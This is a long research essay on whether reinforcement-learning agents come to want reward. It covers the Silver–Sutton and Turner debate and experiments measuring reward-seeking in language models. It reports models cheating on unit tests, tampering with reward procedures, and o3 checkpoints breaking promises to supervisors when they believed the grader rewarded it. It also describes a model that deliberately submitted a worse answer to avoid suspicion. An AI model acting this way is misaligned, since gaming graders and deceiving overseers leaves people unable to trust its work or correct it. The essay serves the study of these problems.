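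The abstract's claim that reward is enough to "drive" intelligent behaviour is also ambiguous. "Drive" could mean that reward causes the behaviour, as wind drives a windmill, or that it motivates the agent, as ambition drives a politician. Slides from the McGill University course on the paper by Silver and colleagues suggest "Interaction + Goals are enough" as a better title. That title would avoid implying that reward is pleasant, but "goals" sounds even more like a motive.

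On the whole, the text supports reading the main hypothesis as a description of a problem, and the conjecture leaves the agent's motives open. The text does not discuss an agent that takes over its own reward signal. Silver and colleagues mention a "desire to manipulate the reward signal", but they mean the desire of researchers who think that only a carefully built reward could produce general intelligence.

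### Turner, Ngo and two targets

Turner at first read *Reward is enough* as a claim about agents' motives, and called its thesis "just so wrong". In the comments under *Reward is not the optimization target*, he offered the paper as evidence that specialists in reinforcement learning were confused. He argued that if they understood his point, some of them would have objected to the paper, but he had found nobody who did in a 15-minute search.

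Richard Ngo, who wrote *AGI safety from first principles*, replied that the paper was consistent with Turner's essay, because reward can be enough to drive intelligent-seeming behaviour whether or not the trained policy aims at it. He thought Turner was arguing like someone who learns that people don't aim at genetic fitness and concludes that biologists are wrong to describe evolution as optimising it.

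Ngo proposed that writers distinguish the algorithm's optimisation target from the policy's optimisation target and avoid "the agent's target", which could mean either. For the corridor robot, the algorithm's target is the expected return from the scale, while the policy's target might be tidy corridors. He disliked the title of Turner's essay because it implies that there is only one target. He predicted that reinforcement learning researchers would mostly give sensible answers about trained policies if asked in these terms.

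Turner then conceded that he had misunderstood part of the paper, even on rereading it, and that the paper was "much less egregious" than he had thought. He provisionally withdrew his earlier comment, but he still disagreed with parts of the paper and thought that Sutton and his co-authors didn't understand the key points. Ngo's reading of the text was the stronger one. Turner's remaining charge, about what the authors believe, is hard to test because the paper sets aside the nature of the agent.

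Ngo and Turner agreed that capable agents will think about reward, and Turner softened a sentence in the essay to allow for it. Ngo then argued that if agents come to want reward strongly as a means to other things, some will plausibly want it for its own sake, unless the two kinds of wanting form in very different ways. He added that the line between them is not clear-cut in people.

Chris van Merwijk, who co-wrote *Risks from Learned Optimization*, doubted that the wording mattered. One person might call the reward function an objective and add that it affects behaviour only through reinforcement and doesn't encode the model's goal. Another might deny that it is an objective and add the same qualifications. He could see no difference between their predictions about the network. Turner thought the first description was wrong, like calling a blue cake red. Van Merwijk is right that the two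 descriptions lead to the same predictions when people give them in full, but in practice people usually leave out the qualifications.

A later comment under *Reward is not the optimization target*, for example, describes Turner challenging Yoshua Bengio at a workshop over a slide about reward maximisation. Bengio was incredulous that he disagreed. Another commenter suggested that they had talked past each other, with Bengio describing what training searches for and Turner describing what the resulting policy does. Turner didn't accept this, because Bengio's next slide cited Cohen's paper on agents that take over their reward, which is about how advanced agents will act. He added that Bengio had later seemed to retreat, though in a way that didn't fit the slides. Ngo's vocabulary would have helped them find out whether they disagreed, but not who was right about the policy.

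Steven Byrnes quoted the blogger Nostalgebraist, who wrote that reinforcement learning (RL) "is not a technique" but an extremely general problem statement. If this is right, Byrnes wrote, he was very reluctant to say anything about "RL agents in general", because they are too diverse. His caution counts equally against the argument that such agents want reward by definition and against a blanket claim that they don't.

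### What Sutton and Silver have said since

Sutton's clearest support for the problem reading is in the AIhub interview, where he goes beyond his remark that reward is enough for the problem and not for the solution. He drew on the neuroscientist David Marr, who distinguished three levels at which to explain a system, namely what it computes and why, the algorithm it uses, and its physical machinery. Sutton thinks AI has neglected the first level, and he places reinforcement learning there. On this view, reward helps explain what the computation is for, and what a particular network represents is a question for the lower levels.

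Yet in the same conversation Sutton said, "Maybe we are just reward maximisers", and added that this doesn't demean us. In his view, a person who wants money, a nice house and good relationships has only one goal, and these are strategies for reaching it. That sounds like a claim about motives. But he also said that "we don't know what our rewards are", and people can hardly aim deliberately at a signal they can't identify. He probably means that their choices, taken together, maximise something.

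Hanson, who trained in animal behaviour, gave him a case that tests the stronger reading. In the 1970s, experimenters placed a bowl of food at the back of a cage where an animal had learned to press a lever for food. The animal ignored the bowl and kept pressing. When the experimenters locked the lever, the animal ate some of the free food, then went back to see whether the lever worked. An animal that wanted only the food, for the least effort, would have used the bowl from the start.

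Sutton answered that rewards probably include intrinsic motivation, such as the value of coming to understand the world. He may be right. But if this is meant to explain what the animal wants, it accounts for the surprising behaviour by adding to the reward, and a similar addition could explain almost any behaviour. The objection is weaker if Sutton is describing the problem that evolution posed, since a taste for activity could well help an animal survive.

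He also told Hanson that a chess player's sense of doing well comes from the value function, since the reward is zero until the game ends. In his account, dopamine signals a change in predicted reward, not the reward itself. The agent therefore acts from moment to moment on a learned prediction, much as it does in Byrnes's account. But Sutton describes the value function simply as a prediction of the reward, while Byrnes expects it to diverge from the reward whenever the agent enters new kinds of situation. How quickly further learning corrects the prediction is an empirical question and will vary between agents.

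In September 2025 Sutton told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that having a goal is the essence of intelligence, and that language models mimic people instead of working out what to do. Sutton's standard is stricter than McCarthy's definition, which requires only the ability to achieve goals. A good assistant might be able to achieve whatever goals people give it while having few of its own.

Sutton had also told Hanson that reward is the modern way to formulate a goal. Together, the two remarks don't imply that an intelligent system must want reward. If an agent wants pebbles, a reward of 1 per pebble formulates its goal, but the agent still wants pebbles rather than reward.

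Silver has said less about agents' motives. A 2026 profile, *The Man Behind AlphaGo Thinks AI Is Taking the Wrong Path*, raises the possibility that his new company's system will find optimal solutions that conflict with human interests. Silver answers that developing the system in simulations will help, because people can watch how an agent treats others, even those less intelligent than itself. This treats the agent's conduct as something to discover, which fits the reading that the hypotheses describe a problem. But a simulation can only show how an agent handles the choices it contains. If the reward is a variable in the program with no counterpart in the simulated world, the agent cannot seize it, and an agent that wanted reward might behave just like one that wanted to do the task.

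Silver and Sutton's 2025 proposal for a reward that adapts to each user works only if the agent's behaviour keeps following the reward as the reward changes. An agent that had settled on aims of its own might resist the change.

Journalists also use the ambiguous phrase. Fortune (2026) describes reinforcement learning as a method in which a model learns "to maximize a reward" set by its trainer. A specialist can read this as a description of the algorithm, but most readers will take it as a claim about what the model wants.

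### Four combinations

Whether reward is enough to produce an agent's abilities is a separate question from whether the agent aims at reward, and any combination of answers is possible.

| | The trained agent aims at reward | The trained agent aims at something else |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward was enough for its abilities** | A pebble collector that learned everything from its reward, and takes over the pebble counter when it can | A pebble collector with the same training that wants pebbles, and leaves the counter alone |
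| **Its abilities needed another source** | A language model, pretrained on text and then trained with reward, that writes whatever code the tests will pass | A language model with the same training that wants its code to work, even where no test will check it |

Each of these descriptions is consistent, so neither answer implies the other. Evidence that language models got their breadth from human text counts against the top row but doesn't settle the column. Evidence that a model cheats on its tests does bear on the column. One reviewer of Turner's essay counts the coding behaviour of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model that tampered with unit tests, as a real example of reward seeking, but is unsure how deep or strategic such behaviour will become. If the reviewer is right, that model belongs at the bottom left, and its behaviour doesn't show that reward was the source of its skill.

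Most of the writers take a position on only one of the two questions. Silver and colleagues argue for the top row without choosing a column. Cohen argues for the left-hand column, and his argument works equally well for an agent first trained on internet text. Byrnes takes a position on both, and his agents, at least those that learn within a lifetime, belong mostly in the bottom right.

### Where the two questions meet

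The pebble collector at the top right earns as much reward as any agent could, so long as the counter is out of reach. Once the counter is within reach, an agent that took it over would earn more, so the pebble collector no longer maximises reward. An agent that earns the highest possible return in every environment, including those where it can seize the reward signal, has to seize it whenever doing so increases its return, whatever happens to the pebbles. Turner's definition of a reward optimizer concerns only an agent's choices, so this agent counts as one, and no perfect maximiser belongs in the right-hand column.

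Real agents are imperfect, and Silver and colleagues ask only that an agent perform well. Suppose an inspector gives a kitchen robot a mark out of 10 every day for 300 days, and the best that honest cleaning can earn is 9 a day, or 2,700 in all. In some kitchens the inspector leaves the marking tablet within reach, and a robot that gives itself 10 every day gets 3,000. An honest robot in those kitchens still earns 90% of the maximum. If the tablet is within reach in one kitchen out of a hundred, the best possible average across all kitchens is 2,703, and the honest robot earns 99.9% of it. An agent can therefore come very close to the highest reward, on average, without aiming at reward.

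The result changes if the tablet accepts any number, because a robot could then enter 1,000 a day and collect 300,000. The honest robot would get less than 1% of the maximum in that kitchen, and less than half of the best possible average over all hundred kitchens. So the link between high reward and aiming at reward depends on how much more reward tampering yields, how often the chance arises, and whether the agent has to do well in every environment or only on average. Even a robot that tampers wherever it can might have a further purpose, such as keeping itself in use.

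Knowing what an agent would have to do to earn the most reward is not enough to predict what kind of agent training would produce. In a comment on Turner's essay, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that training will tend to select agents that choose whatever they expect to bring reward, because such agents earn more of it. Byrnes replied that an agent might come to like the task early on, while doing the task and seeking reward still lead to the same behavior, and later avoid experiences that would change that preference.

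Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, suggested when each of them would be right. Byrnes's story is plausible if reward and task agree almost perfectly except where the agent seizes complete control of the reward. It is less plausible if they often differ slightly, as they do when people rate an agent's answers. Suppose that, over 10,000 training tasks, an answer written to please the rater scores 9.2 on average and the best honest answer scores 9. Writing to please then scores 2,000 more in total, and training has 10,000 opportunities to strengthen the habit. A tablet that never appears in training adds nothing, however much reward it would give. Byrnes answered that the policy with slightly higher reward doesn't always win, because regularisation, which developers add to keep networks simple, could favour one that gets slightly less.

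The 2021 paper's definitions make one route to reward seeking easier. Silver and colleagues count reward as one of the agent's observations, so their agent can see the number. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who also commented on Turner's essay, described how such an agent might come to want it. A curious agent notices the number, works out that it varies with its own behaviour, and wonders whether to try to raise it. Making the answer "yes" slightly more likely increases reward, so training pushes that way. Quintin Pope objected that the algorithm can't reinforce an answer the agent never tries. Another commenter added the exception that learning from other actions can generalise to an untried one.

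Access to the signal can also weaken the case for the top row. A robot that can enter its own marks no longer needs to recognise dirty plates or get on with children. It only needs to keep the tablet working, which takes few of the abilities on Silver and colleagues' list. If people try to take the tablet back, a robot that wants high marks needs planning and social skill again, but now to use against them.

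Silver and colleagues argue that a learner must eventually acquire whatever abilities its environment repeatedly requires, and this applies to tampering as much as to language. In a kitchen where the tablet is within reach every day, high reward requires skill with the tablet, among other things. It would be odd to accept the argument for language and reject it for tampering. Turner replies that an agent will avoid whatever would change its aims, but an agent that protects its aims in this way is no longer a learner that keeps improving its return.

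The word "repeatedly" limits this claim, however, because an agent can take permanent control of its reward only once and so can't learn to do it by trial and error. It would have to plan the takeover in advance, or extend a habit it had learned from smaller acts of tampering.

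## What experiments show about the goals of agents trained on reward

To find out which of several possible aims an agent has, experimenters have to separate things that occurred together in training. They first did this with game-playing agents.

### The agent that ran past the coin

In the video game CoinRun, a character runs and jumps through a level to reach a coin. In 2022 Lauro Langosco and colleagues described an agent trained with a reward for collecting the coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When they moved the coin, the agent ran past it to the end of the level, still handling the obstacles on the way. This is the standard example of goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that coincided with reward only during training.

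The designers rewarded the agent for exactly what they wanted, which was reaching the coin. But running right brought the same reward in every training level, so the reward did not favour the coin over the end of the level. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) compares the agent to a program that was meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays but learned to recognise which hospital took them.

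The result supports Turner's view that an agent can acquire a goal that merely accompanies reward. It is weaker evidence that the agent didn't want reward. An agent that wanted reward, but had only ever seen the coin at the end of a level, would have had to guess whether reward came from the coin or from reaching the end, and might have guessed wrong. Nobody could tell the CoinRun agent which one earned reward, because its only input was images of the game, but an experimenter can tell a language model this.

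Designers can often prevent this kind of failure by varying the coin's position during training. Højmark and colleagues warn that this may not work on a model that seeks reward. Such a model adjusts to whatever each new level rewards, so it scores as well as a model with the intended aim, and training creates no pressure to change it.

### Why cheating on a test settles little

Suppose a developer rewards a coding model when its program passes ten automatic tests. Instead of solving the problem, the model writes a program that recognises the ten test inputs and returns the expected answers. This is called specification gaming, and it is common. According to Højmark and colleagues, the evaluator METR detected a higher rate of cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had run with the same agent software.

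Several quite different models would cheat in this way. Their behavior differs only when something changes, for example when a model learns that the ten tests no longer affect its reward.

| What drives the model | Why it writes in the answers | What it does when the tests stop counting |
|---|---|---|
| It wants reward | Passing the tests earns reward | Turns to whatever earns reward now |
| It wants the tests to pass | The answers make them pass | Carries on |
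| It repeats a habit that training rewarded | The task looks like earlier ones where the trick worked | Carries on until training weakens the habit |
| It thinks the developers want this | It is trying to help | Carries on until they convince it otherwise |

The last row comes from a footnote in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. When an honest model loses reward for refusing to write in an answer, training might change the model's belief about what its developers want rather than make it want to cheat.

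Seeing the model cheat once does little to distinguish the first three explanations. Suppose an observer starts out thinking that they are equally likely, and expects a reward seeker or a test passer to cheat 90% of the time and a creature of habit 80% of the time. After one cheat, the probabilities become 34.6%, 34.6% and 30.8%. Now suppose the model learns that the tests don't count, and cheats again. If the observer expected a reward seeker to cheat in this case only 10% of the time, and the others as often as before, the probability of reward seeking falls to about 6%.

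*Reward hacking is becoming more sophisticated and deliberate in frontier LLMs* argues that older systems usually found such tricks by accident, whereas recent models often reason about how people will evaluate them and then cheat in several planned steps. If so, blind habit poorly explains many recent cases. But a model can plan carefully to pass a test without caring about the reward that depends on it.

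The model's written reasoning doesn't resolve this either. Turner lists four possible explanations for a model writing that some action will bring higher reward. The model may be using "reward" loosely to mean doing well, repeating what people have written about AI, seeking reward as a means to something else, or seeking reward for its own sake.

### Turner's defence and his two predictions

Turner made that list in December 2025, in an essay answering people who had asked whether cheating by language models refuted *Reward is not the optimization target*. He had drafted a post admitting that part of his forecast was wrong before he remembered that the 2022 essay was about agents that want the reward signal itself. He blames the confusion on the phrase "reward hacking", which since 2016 has covered both pursuing the reward signal and specification gaming. He thinks almost everything people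 have observed is specification gaming.

He still rejects the argument by definition and the idea that realistic reward functions represent goals, but neither point depends on how language models behave. His forecast that trained systems won't primarily pursue their reward signal does depend on it, and he cites Anthropic's *Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (2024) to support it.

In that experiment, researchers trained a Claude model on a series of tasks that it could game for reward in progressively worse ways, beginning with flattery. They then gave it a task in which it could alter the procedure that calculated its reward, and it did so in well under 1% of trials. Turner points out that the researchers had been nudging the model towards this behaviour, and he takes its rarity as support for his prediction.

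That is fair, since a model that strongly wanted reward and saw how to get it would have taken the opportunity far more often. But the experiment tests only one route to reward. A model might seek its grader's approval in every ordinary task without thinking of changing the grader. Turner acknowledges this gap, writing that there is no experimental data on models that choose actions because they bring reward but do not tamper with it, and that nobody knows how to test reliably for such a motive.

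He also withdraws an argument he made in 2022. He had reasoned that a desire for reward would have to form early in training to become an agent's main goal, and that the agent would not yet have a concept of reward at that stage. Pretrained language models already have one, so reward training could strengthen their existing thoughts about reward.

This is one of three reasons why Turner now thinks reward seeking is more likely than he did in 2022. Another is that pretrained models have learned the stereotype that clever AIs always try to get reward, and may act it out once they see themselves as clever AIs. The third is that language models have turned out easier to steer than he expected, so a developer who wanted a reward seeker could probably make one. Evidence for this already exists. Højmark and colleagues recount that Samuel Marks and other researchers gave a model beliefs about what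 reward models prefer, and that it then acted on them.

Turner still predicts that ordinary training will not produce a reward optimizer by itself. He has set out what would prove him wrong. A published result would have to meet three conditions:

- Faced with a clear choice, the system picks a higher reward signal without the task over the task without a higher signal, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks.
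- The behaviour comes from standard reinforcement learning, not from instructions to maximise reward or from training on examples of reward maximising.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for instance by altering stored values or deceiving whatever assigns the reward. Finding an unintended way to complete the task is not enough.

His other prediction, about the cause, fails if the first one does and researchers can also rule out that the model was copying stories about badly behaved AI. They could do this by reproducing the result in a model that had never read about AI, by removing the stereotype with a method already known to work, or by credibly tracing the behaviour to reinforcement learning alone.

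Turner deserves credit for committing to clear tests. The third condition is the least clear, because "deceiving" a grader is hard to distinguish from ordinary cheating. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos in which a model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then deliberately submitted a worse solution because a perfect score might look suspicious. The model was trying to deceive whoever checked the score. One incident is far from 70% of choices, but a judge would have to decide how to count such cases.

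### The case for reward seeking

People who expect models to seek reward can accept nearly all of this evidence. In *The behavioral selection model*, which appeared two weeks before Turner's essay, Alex Mallen suggests that many current models finish training without ever trying cheats that would have earned them more reward. On this view, tampering is rare because of what models have tried so far, and more training could change that.

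Mallen also explains why tampering could be rare even among models that aim for reward. Suppose a model's goal is a high reward number in its log files. If it edits only the files, the learning algorithm still uses the original number, so training doesn't strengthen the goal. If the model can't edit the log and passes its tests instead, both numbers rise, so training strengthens the goal. Such a model would look like one that just tries to do its tasks well until it could edit the log.

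This reply makes the hypothesis hard to disprove, so it should come with a testable prediction. Mallen's account implies that if varied training favours general motives over narrow habits, then as that training continues, models should become more responsive to whatever they think will earn reward.

In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) studied o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, and some newer models. During part of the training meant to improve o3's abilities, the model reasoned more and more about how tasks were graded, rewarded or overseen. The increase appeared in alignment tests, ability tests and games. They don't regard such reasoning as harmful in itself, and successful cheating remained very rare over the same period.

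A model can reason about graders without obeying them. *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, a sceptical response, disputes what the published transcripts show. One transcript comes from a test of how much models know about their own situation, and such a question encourages a model to think about testing, whatever its goals are.

### Changing what a model believes about its grader

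Højmark and colleagues, at OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI systems for deception, tried to supply the kind of test Turner had found missing. They call a model reward-seeking to the extent that its behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards. A grader is whatever scores the model in training, in a test or in use. They change the model's belief and see whether its behaviour changes with it.

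The researchers make two copies of a model and train each on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles, memos and style guides. In one copy's documents, OpenAI's automatic grader gives higher scores to code with double quotation marks, while users prefer single ones. The other copy's documents reverse this. The documents describe only what each party prefers and never how AI models respond, so the copies have no behaviour to imitate. The researchers then give both copies ordinary programming tasks and count how often each uses single and double quotation marks.

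If 70% of the first copy's programs use mainly double quotes and 30% of the second copy's do, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users would produce a gap of −40, and one with a fixed habit would produce no gap. A percentage can't rise much when a style is already very common, or fall much when it is very rare, so the researchers usually compare odds instead.

The second party is essential because, in early trials where the documents described only one party's wishes, models assumed that others shared them. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership learned that an invented European law required a certain style, and concluded that the leadership would want to comply.

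To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The test identified the right party in most cases. In one comparison, the version trained to please the grader showed a gap of 81 points between the grader and users. But the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader on three of four sets of tasks. The researchers attribute this to weak training, which is plausible because the original model already leaned that way.

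They then tested four checkpoints of o3, versions saved at successive stages of a training run that aimed at ability and included no safety training. For each checkpoint they made 36 altered copies, covering three features of programming style and every pairing of the grader, users, OpenAI's leadership and European law, in both directions. Averaged over 14 sets of tasks, the gap in favour of the grader grew from the early to the late checkpoints, while the gaps between the other parties changed comparatively little. The growth was clear on some sets of tasks but doubtful on two of the four main ones.

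### A promise to a supervisor

The researchers repeated the test using honesty instead, because quotation marks are a matter of taste. A model could finish a programming task only by using a tool it had promised a supervisor not to use. One copy had learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table gives the share of runs in which the model broke its promise.

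| o3 checkpoint | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

At the early checkpoint, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high when the grader rewarded finishing, and at the late checkpoint they were nearly 70 times as high. The pattern was similar in a second scenario, where the model could falsify a report to regulators.

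The late checkpoint broke the promise almost as often before it had read any of the documents as it did after learning from them that the grader rewards finishing, so learning this didn't teach it to lie. Learning that the grader rewards honesty stopped most of the lying, even though the same documents described a leadership that wanted the task finished.

In the 9% condition, the model kept its word in about nine runs out of ten and left the task undone. A model that wanted above all to finish the task, or that was repeating a habit of finishing, would have broken its promise under either belief about the grader. The late checkpoint's behaviour changed with its belief. Part of the effect may be that reading so much about honesty made the models more honest in general, as the researchers suspect happened at the early checkpoint, where both sets of documents reduced the lying. But that can't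 easily explain why the two copies of the late checkpoint differed so much.

The method also gave the expected result on models that the researchers had not trained. Redwood Research had rewarded two models for passing tests, and both learned to cheat by changing the test files. The average gap in favour of the grader rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b and from 2 to 15 in Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open model. The invented documents never mentioned changing test files, so the training seems to have produced something broader than a habit of doing so.

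### How far the result goes

In their written reasoning, the o3 checkpoints often mentioned the grader's preferences and almost never those of users, the leadership or the law. Some of the gap may therefore come from which preference the model remembered rather than a decision to put the grader first. The two explanations aren't entirely separate, since reward training may make a model think of graders. Højmark and colleagues also considered whether the trend arose because later checkpoints absorbed the documents better or reasoned for longer, and concluded that neither could adequately explain it.

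The evidence for the trend comes from a single training run, and most of the tasks were short. Training on the documents might also have changed the models in ways nobody noticed. Released models may behave differently, because developers add safety training. A commenter on *A toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* noticed that the released o3 scored lower than two checkpoints from its training, and suspected that safety training was the reason. It is unknown whether such training removes an interest in reward or only hides it.

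Studies of networks' internal representations give some independent support. Højmark and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easy to cheat from those that are not, and that this distinction grew during training. When researchers pushed the network's activity away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward. The representation therefore helped produce rewarded behaviour, but this would be true whether the model wanted reward or used the grader as a guide to what people wanted.

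None of these results distinguishes an agent that wants the grader's approval for its own sake from one that wants it as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking to include both.

### Telling the model in the prompt

Højmark and colleagues also tried stating in the prompt what the grader rewards, which takes much less work than using invented documents. They preferred the documents because the o3 checkpoints often ignored the stated preferences and just wrote the code, unless the prompt also told them to think about those preferences. With that instruction, both the early and the late checkpoint shifted towards what the grader rewarded. In one transcript, which the researchers picked as an illustration, a user asked for an odd number, a note indicated that the grader rewarded even ones, and the late checkpoint chose to satisfy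 the grader.

But the gaps measured with the prompts did not grow consistently during training. When the preferences appeared in the user's message, the gap between grader and users grew from 56 points at the early checkpoint to 69 at the late one, while the gap between grader and leadership fell from 50 to 48. When the preferences appeared elsewhere in the prompt, the early checkpoint had the larger gaps. The late checkpoint was also worse at following instructions generally, which would shrink its gaps whatever its goals were.

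GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model that had received safety training, was even less stable. With the preferences in the user's message, it favoured the grader by 19 points in one comparison and 40 in the other. When the researchers added a one-line label hinting that the task had a hidden purpose, the gaps became −9 and −5. In the transcripts, models sometimes guessed that the stated grader was a trap and that the real test was whether they would side with users or with OpenAI, which may explain the change. A model that tries to please whoever is really judging it can therefore appear indifferent to graders.

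### The experiment that would separate the views

The two closest experiments each cover part of what Turner asks for.

| Turner's condition | Anthropic's 2024 tampering test | Højmark and colleagues' test of o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Reward without the task, against the task without reward | Partly | Partly: the grader's wishes against other people's |
| Motive comes from standard training | No: a sequence of tasks led towards tampering | Yes, though the beliefs came from invented documents |
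| The model can influence the reward signal | Yes | No |
| Result | Tampering in well under 1% of trials | Strong response to beliefs about the grader at the late checkpoint |

A decisive experiment would combine them. Researchers would make two copies of a model from an ordinary training run. One copy would learn from invented documents that finishing a task records no reward, and that some other available action, useless to anyone, records the maximum. The other copy would learn the opposite. Researchers would give both copies many kinds of task. If the model's goal is to complete its tasks, both copies would finish them. If its goal is reward, the copy that expects reward for finishing would finish them, and the other would leave more than 70% undone. To meet Turner's third condition, the useless action would have to interfere with the reward signal, inside a closed test environment.

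Neither Højmark and colleagues nor the Anthropic researchers ran this experiment. The 9% result comes closest, since the late checkpoint gave up the task for what the grader supposedly rewarded. But keeping a promise is worth something in itself, so the checkpoint wasn't choosing between a task and a number with no value of its own.

A model could also pass for the wrong reason. Mallen describes a similar procedure, the "honest test", in which developers credibly offer high reward for harmful or useless behaviour. A simple reward seeker accepts, but a model that mainly wants to stay in use declines because it expects developers to remove any tendency to accept before release. Mallen stresses in a later post, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, that models with different motives can behave almost identically in training and very differently in use. The invented documents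 would therefore also have to convince the model that nobody would act on its choice.

The most direct test of Turner's second prediction is to repeat the experiment on a model whose pretraining text contained nothing about AI, reward hacking or alignment. Developers would have to filter the training data and pretrain a capable model from scratch, which would cost far more than altering copies of an existing one.

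## Safety proposals built on each view of reward

Developers have to choose rewards before anyone has settled whether training produces agents that want them. If a reward can express any goal and a well-trained agent pursues that goal, safety depends mostly on finding the right reward. But if reward only shapes an agent, even a perfect reward could leave it with the wrong aims, so designers should pay more attention to what each stage of training strengthens.

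### Learning the reward from people

People can often recognise a good email or a well-run business, but nobody can write a formula for either. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) proposes a research programme based on this. In reward modelling, which is also used to train today's language models, a reward model learns from people's judgements and supplies the agent's rewards. The reward model and the agent learn at the same time, so the user can keep correcting the reward model as the agent finds new ways to behave.

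The programme assumes, first, that "we can learn user intentions to a sufficiently high accuracy". Leike and colleagues find this plausible because most people learn to read each other's intentions, and because networks have learned other concepts that nobody can define exactly, such as what makes a picture a picture of a cat. The second assumption is that, for many tasks, judging an outcome is easier than producing it. Reviewing a research paper, for example, usually takes less work than writing one. Yes-or-no questions are an exception, because a judge who doesn't know the answer can't tell whether the agent got it right, but Leike and colleagues expect the assumption to hold if the agent must also explain its answer.

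Some outcomes are too complex for a person to judge alone. For these, Leike and colleagues propose using the same method to train assistants on easier tasks, so that the assistants can help the user judge. If the agent's task is to write a fantasy novel, one assistant could summarise the plot, another check the grammar, and another follow the development of the characters. Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes by the assistants would lead to larger ones in the agents trained with their help.

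Leike and colleagues also argue briefly that a suitable reward exists. They collect every history in which the agent behaves acceptably, and reward the agent every few steps only if its history so far is in the collection. As long as the collection isn't empty, an agent that maximises this reward will behave acceptably. Bowling and colleagues rescue the reward hypothesis in a similar way, by letting the observation contain the whole history. Both arguments have the same limitation, because a reward can exist without anyone being able to learn it. Leike and colleagues accept this, and they warn readers not to treat their programme as a plan that would achieve alignment if carried out.

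One advantage Leike and colleagues claim for reward modelling is that "if we understand the reward function, we know what the agent is optimizing for". Turner denies this. Leike and colleagues discuss a gap between the reward model and what the agent seems to be optimising, but attribute it mostly to sparse rewards, poor exploration or stalled training. The CoinRun agent doesn't fit that explanation very well, since it learned to earn the reward in training and still ran past the coin.

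The programme's authors thought its greatest weakness might be that an agent could exploit errors in the reward model. They reproduce an experiment on three Atari games in which researchers froze a fully trained reward model and trained a new agent on it. The agent's score from the reward model rose while its real score in the game collapsed. Users can correct such errors by continuing to give feedback during training. Feedback doesn't protect the reward model's code or the memory that stores the reward, so preventing tampering also requires secure software and hardware.

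### How accurate is accurate enough

A reward model will always contain some error, so it matters what "sufficiently high accuracy" means. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, study one common kind of error. Suppose Alice chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that wrongly concludes she likes them will cook her more vegetables when it should look for healthier ice cream.

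They use a three-state environment to show how much damage such a mistake can do. In the common state the reward is 0, and an agent that tries to leave usually fails. When it succeeds, it reaches a stepping stone, where the reward is −1. It can stay there or move on to the goal, which gives a large reward and then returns the agent to the common state. If the goal gives 100 and each attempt to leave the common state has a 1% chance of success, a full cycle takes 102 steps on average and yields a total reward of 99.

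Now suppose the designer's proxy is correct everywhere except at the stepping stone, where it gives 5 instead of −1.

| What the agent does | True reward per step | Proxy reward per step |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps going to the goal | 0.97 | 1.03 |
| Stops at the stepping stone for good | −1 | 5 |
| Never leaves the common state | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the proxy stops at the stepping stone, which is the worst it can do under the true reward. With these numbers, any proxy reward above 0.99 at the stepping stone has the same effect, so an error of 2 on a scale that goes up to 100 is enough to cause it.

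Marklund and colleagues describe such a proxy as a blend of reward and value, where value includes future reward. In this example, a blend of 97% reward and 3% value is already disastrous. They prove that any given degree of blending, however small, is disastrous if the goal's reward is large enough and the goal is hard enough to revisit.

Reward learning tends to produce this blend because people who compare two clips of behaviour think about what will happen next. A clip that ends at the foot of a ladder looks better if the ladder leads to a key. The standard algorithm assumes the person counts only the reward inside the clip, so it assigns reward to reaching the ladder itself. If people compare only single moves from the same state, and the comparisons link all the states, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant.

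In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the agent had to climb a ladder and fetch a key, but its learned reward function rewarded it for being near the top, so it stayed on the top rung. Marklund and colleagues worry about an AI therapist for obsessive-compulsive disorder that learned its reward from transcripts of real therapy. Patients learn to resist a compulsion for a minute, then for longer. If the reward credits the one-minute successes, a therapist that keeps producing them will get more reward than one that cures the patient and loses the work. They also describe an agent whose users want it to shut down. If it gets a little reward for each step towards shutting down, it has a reason to stay on and keep taking such steps.

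The theorems cover only the three-state example, and Marklund and colleagues say their definition of blending is probably too strict for real systems. They expect similar problems wherever the best states are hard to revisit and the promising ones are easy to stay in. Their result doesn't depend on the agent wanting reward, since a policy can get stuck on a ladder without having any concept of reward. But the result applies to policies that score as highly as possible, and a policy that settled on fetching keys before it found the ladder trick might never get stuck.

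### Silver and Sutton's plan

Silver and Sutton expect their agents to keep learning, so a reward fixed at the start is inadequate. They suggest using a neural network as the reward function. It would take the agent's interactions with the user and the environment as input and output a single number. For the goal of better fitness, it would combine the user's heart rate, sleep and steps, and for learning Spanish it could use exam results.

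The user also reports how satisfied they are, and the network adjusts the combination. Suppose it starts by giving 1 point for each hour of sleep and 0.5 for every thousand steps. A day with 8 hours of sleep and 8,000 steps earns 12 points. The agent discovers it can get 16 by pushing the user to walk 20,000 steps and sleep 6 hours. The user complains of exhaustion, and the network cuts the points for steps to 0.1 per thousand. The first day is now worth 8.8 points and the second 8, so the agent has a reason to let the user sleep.

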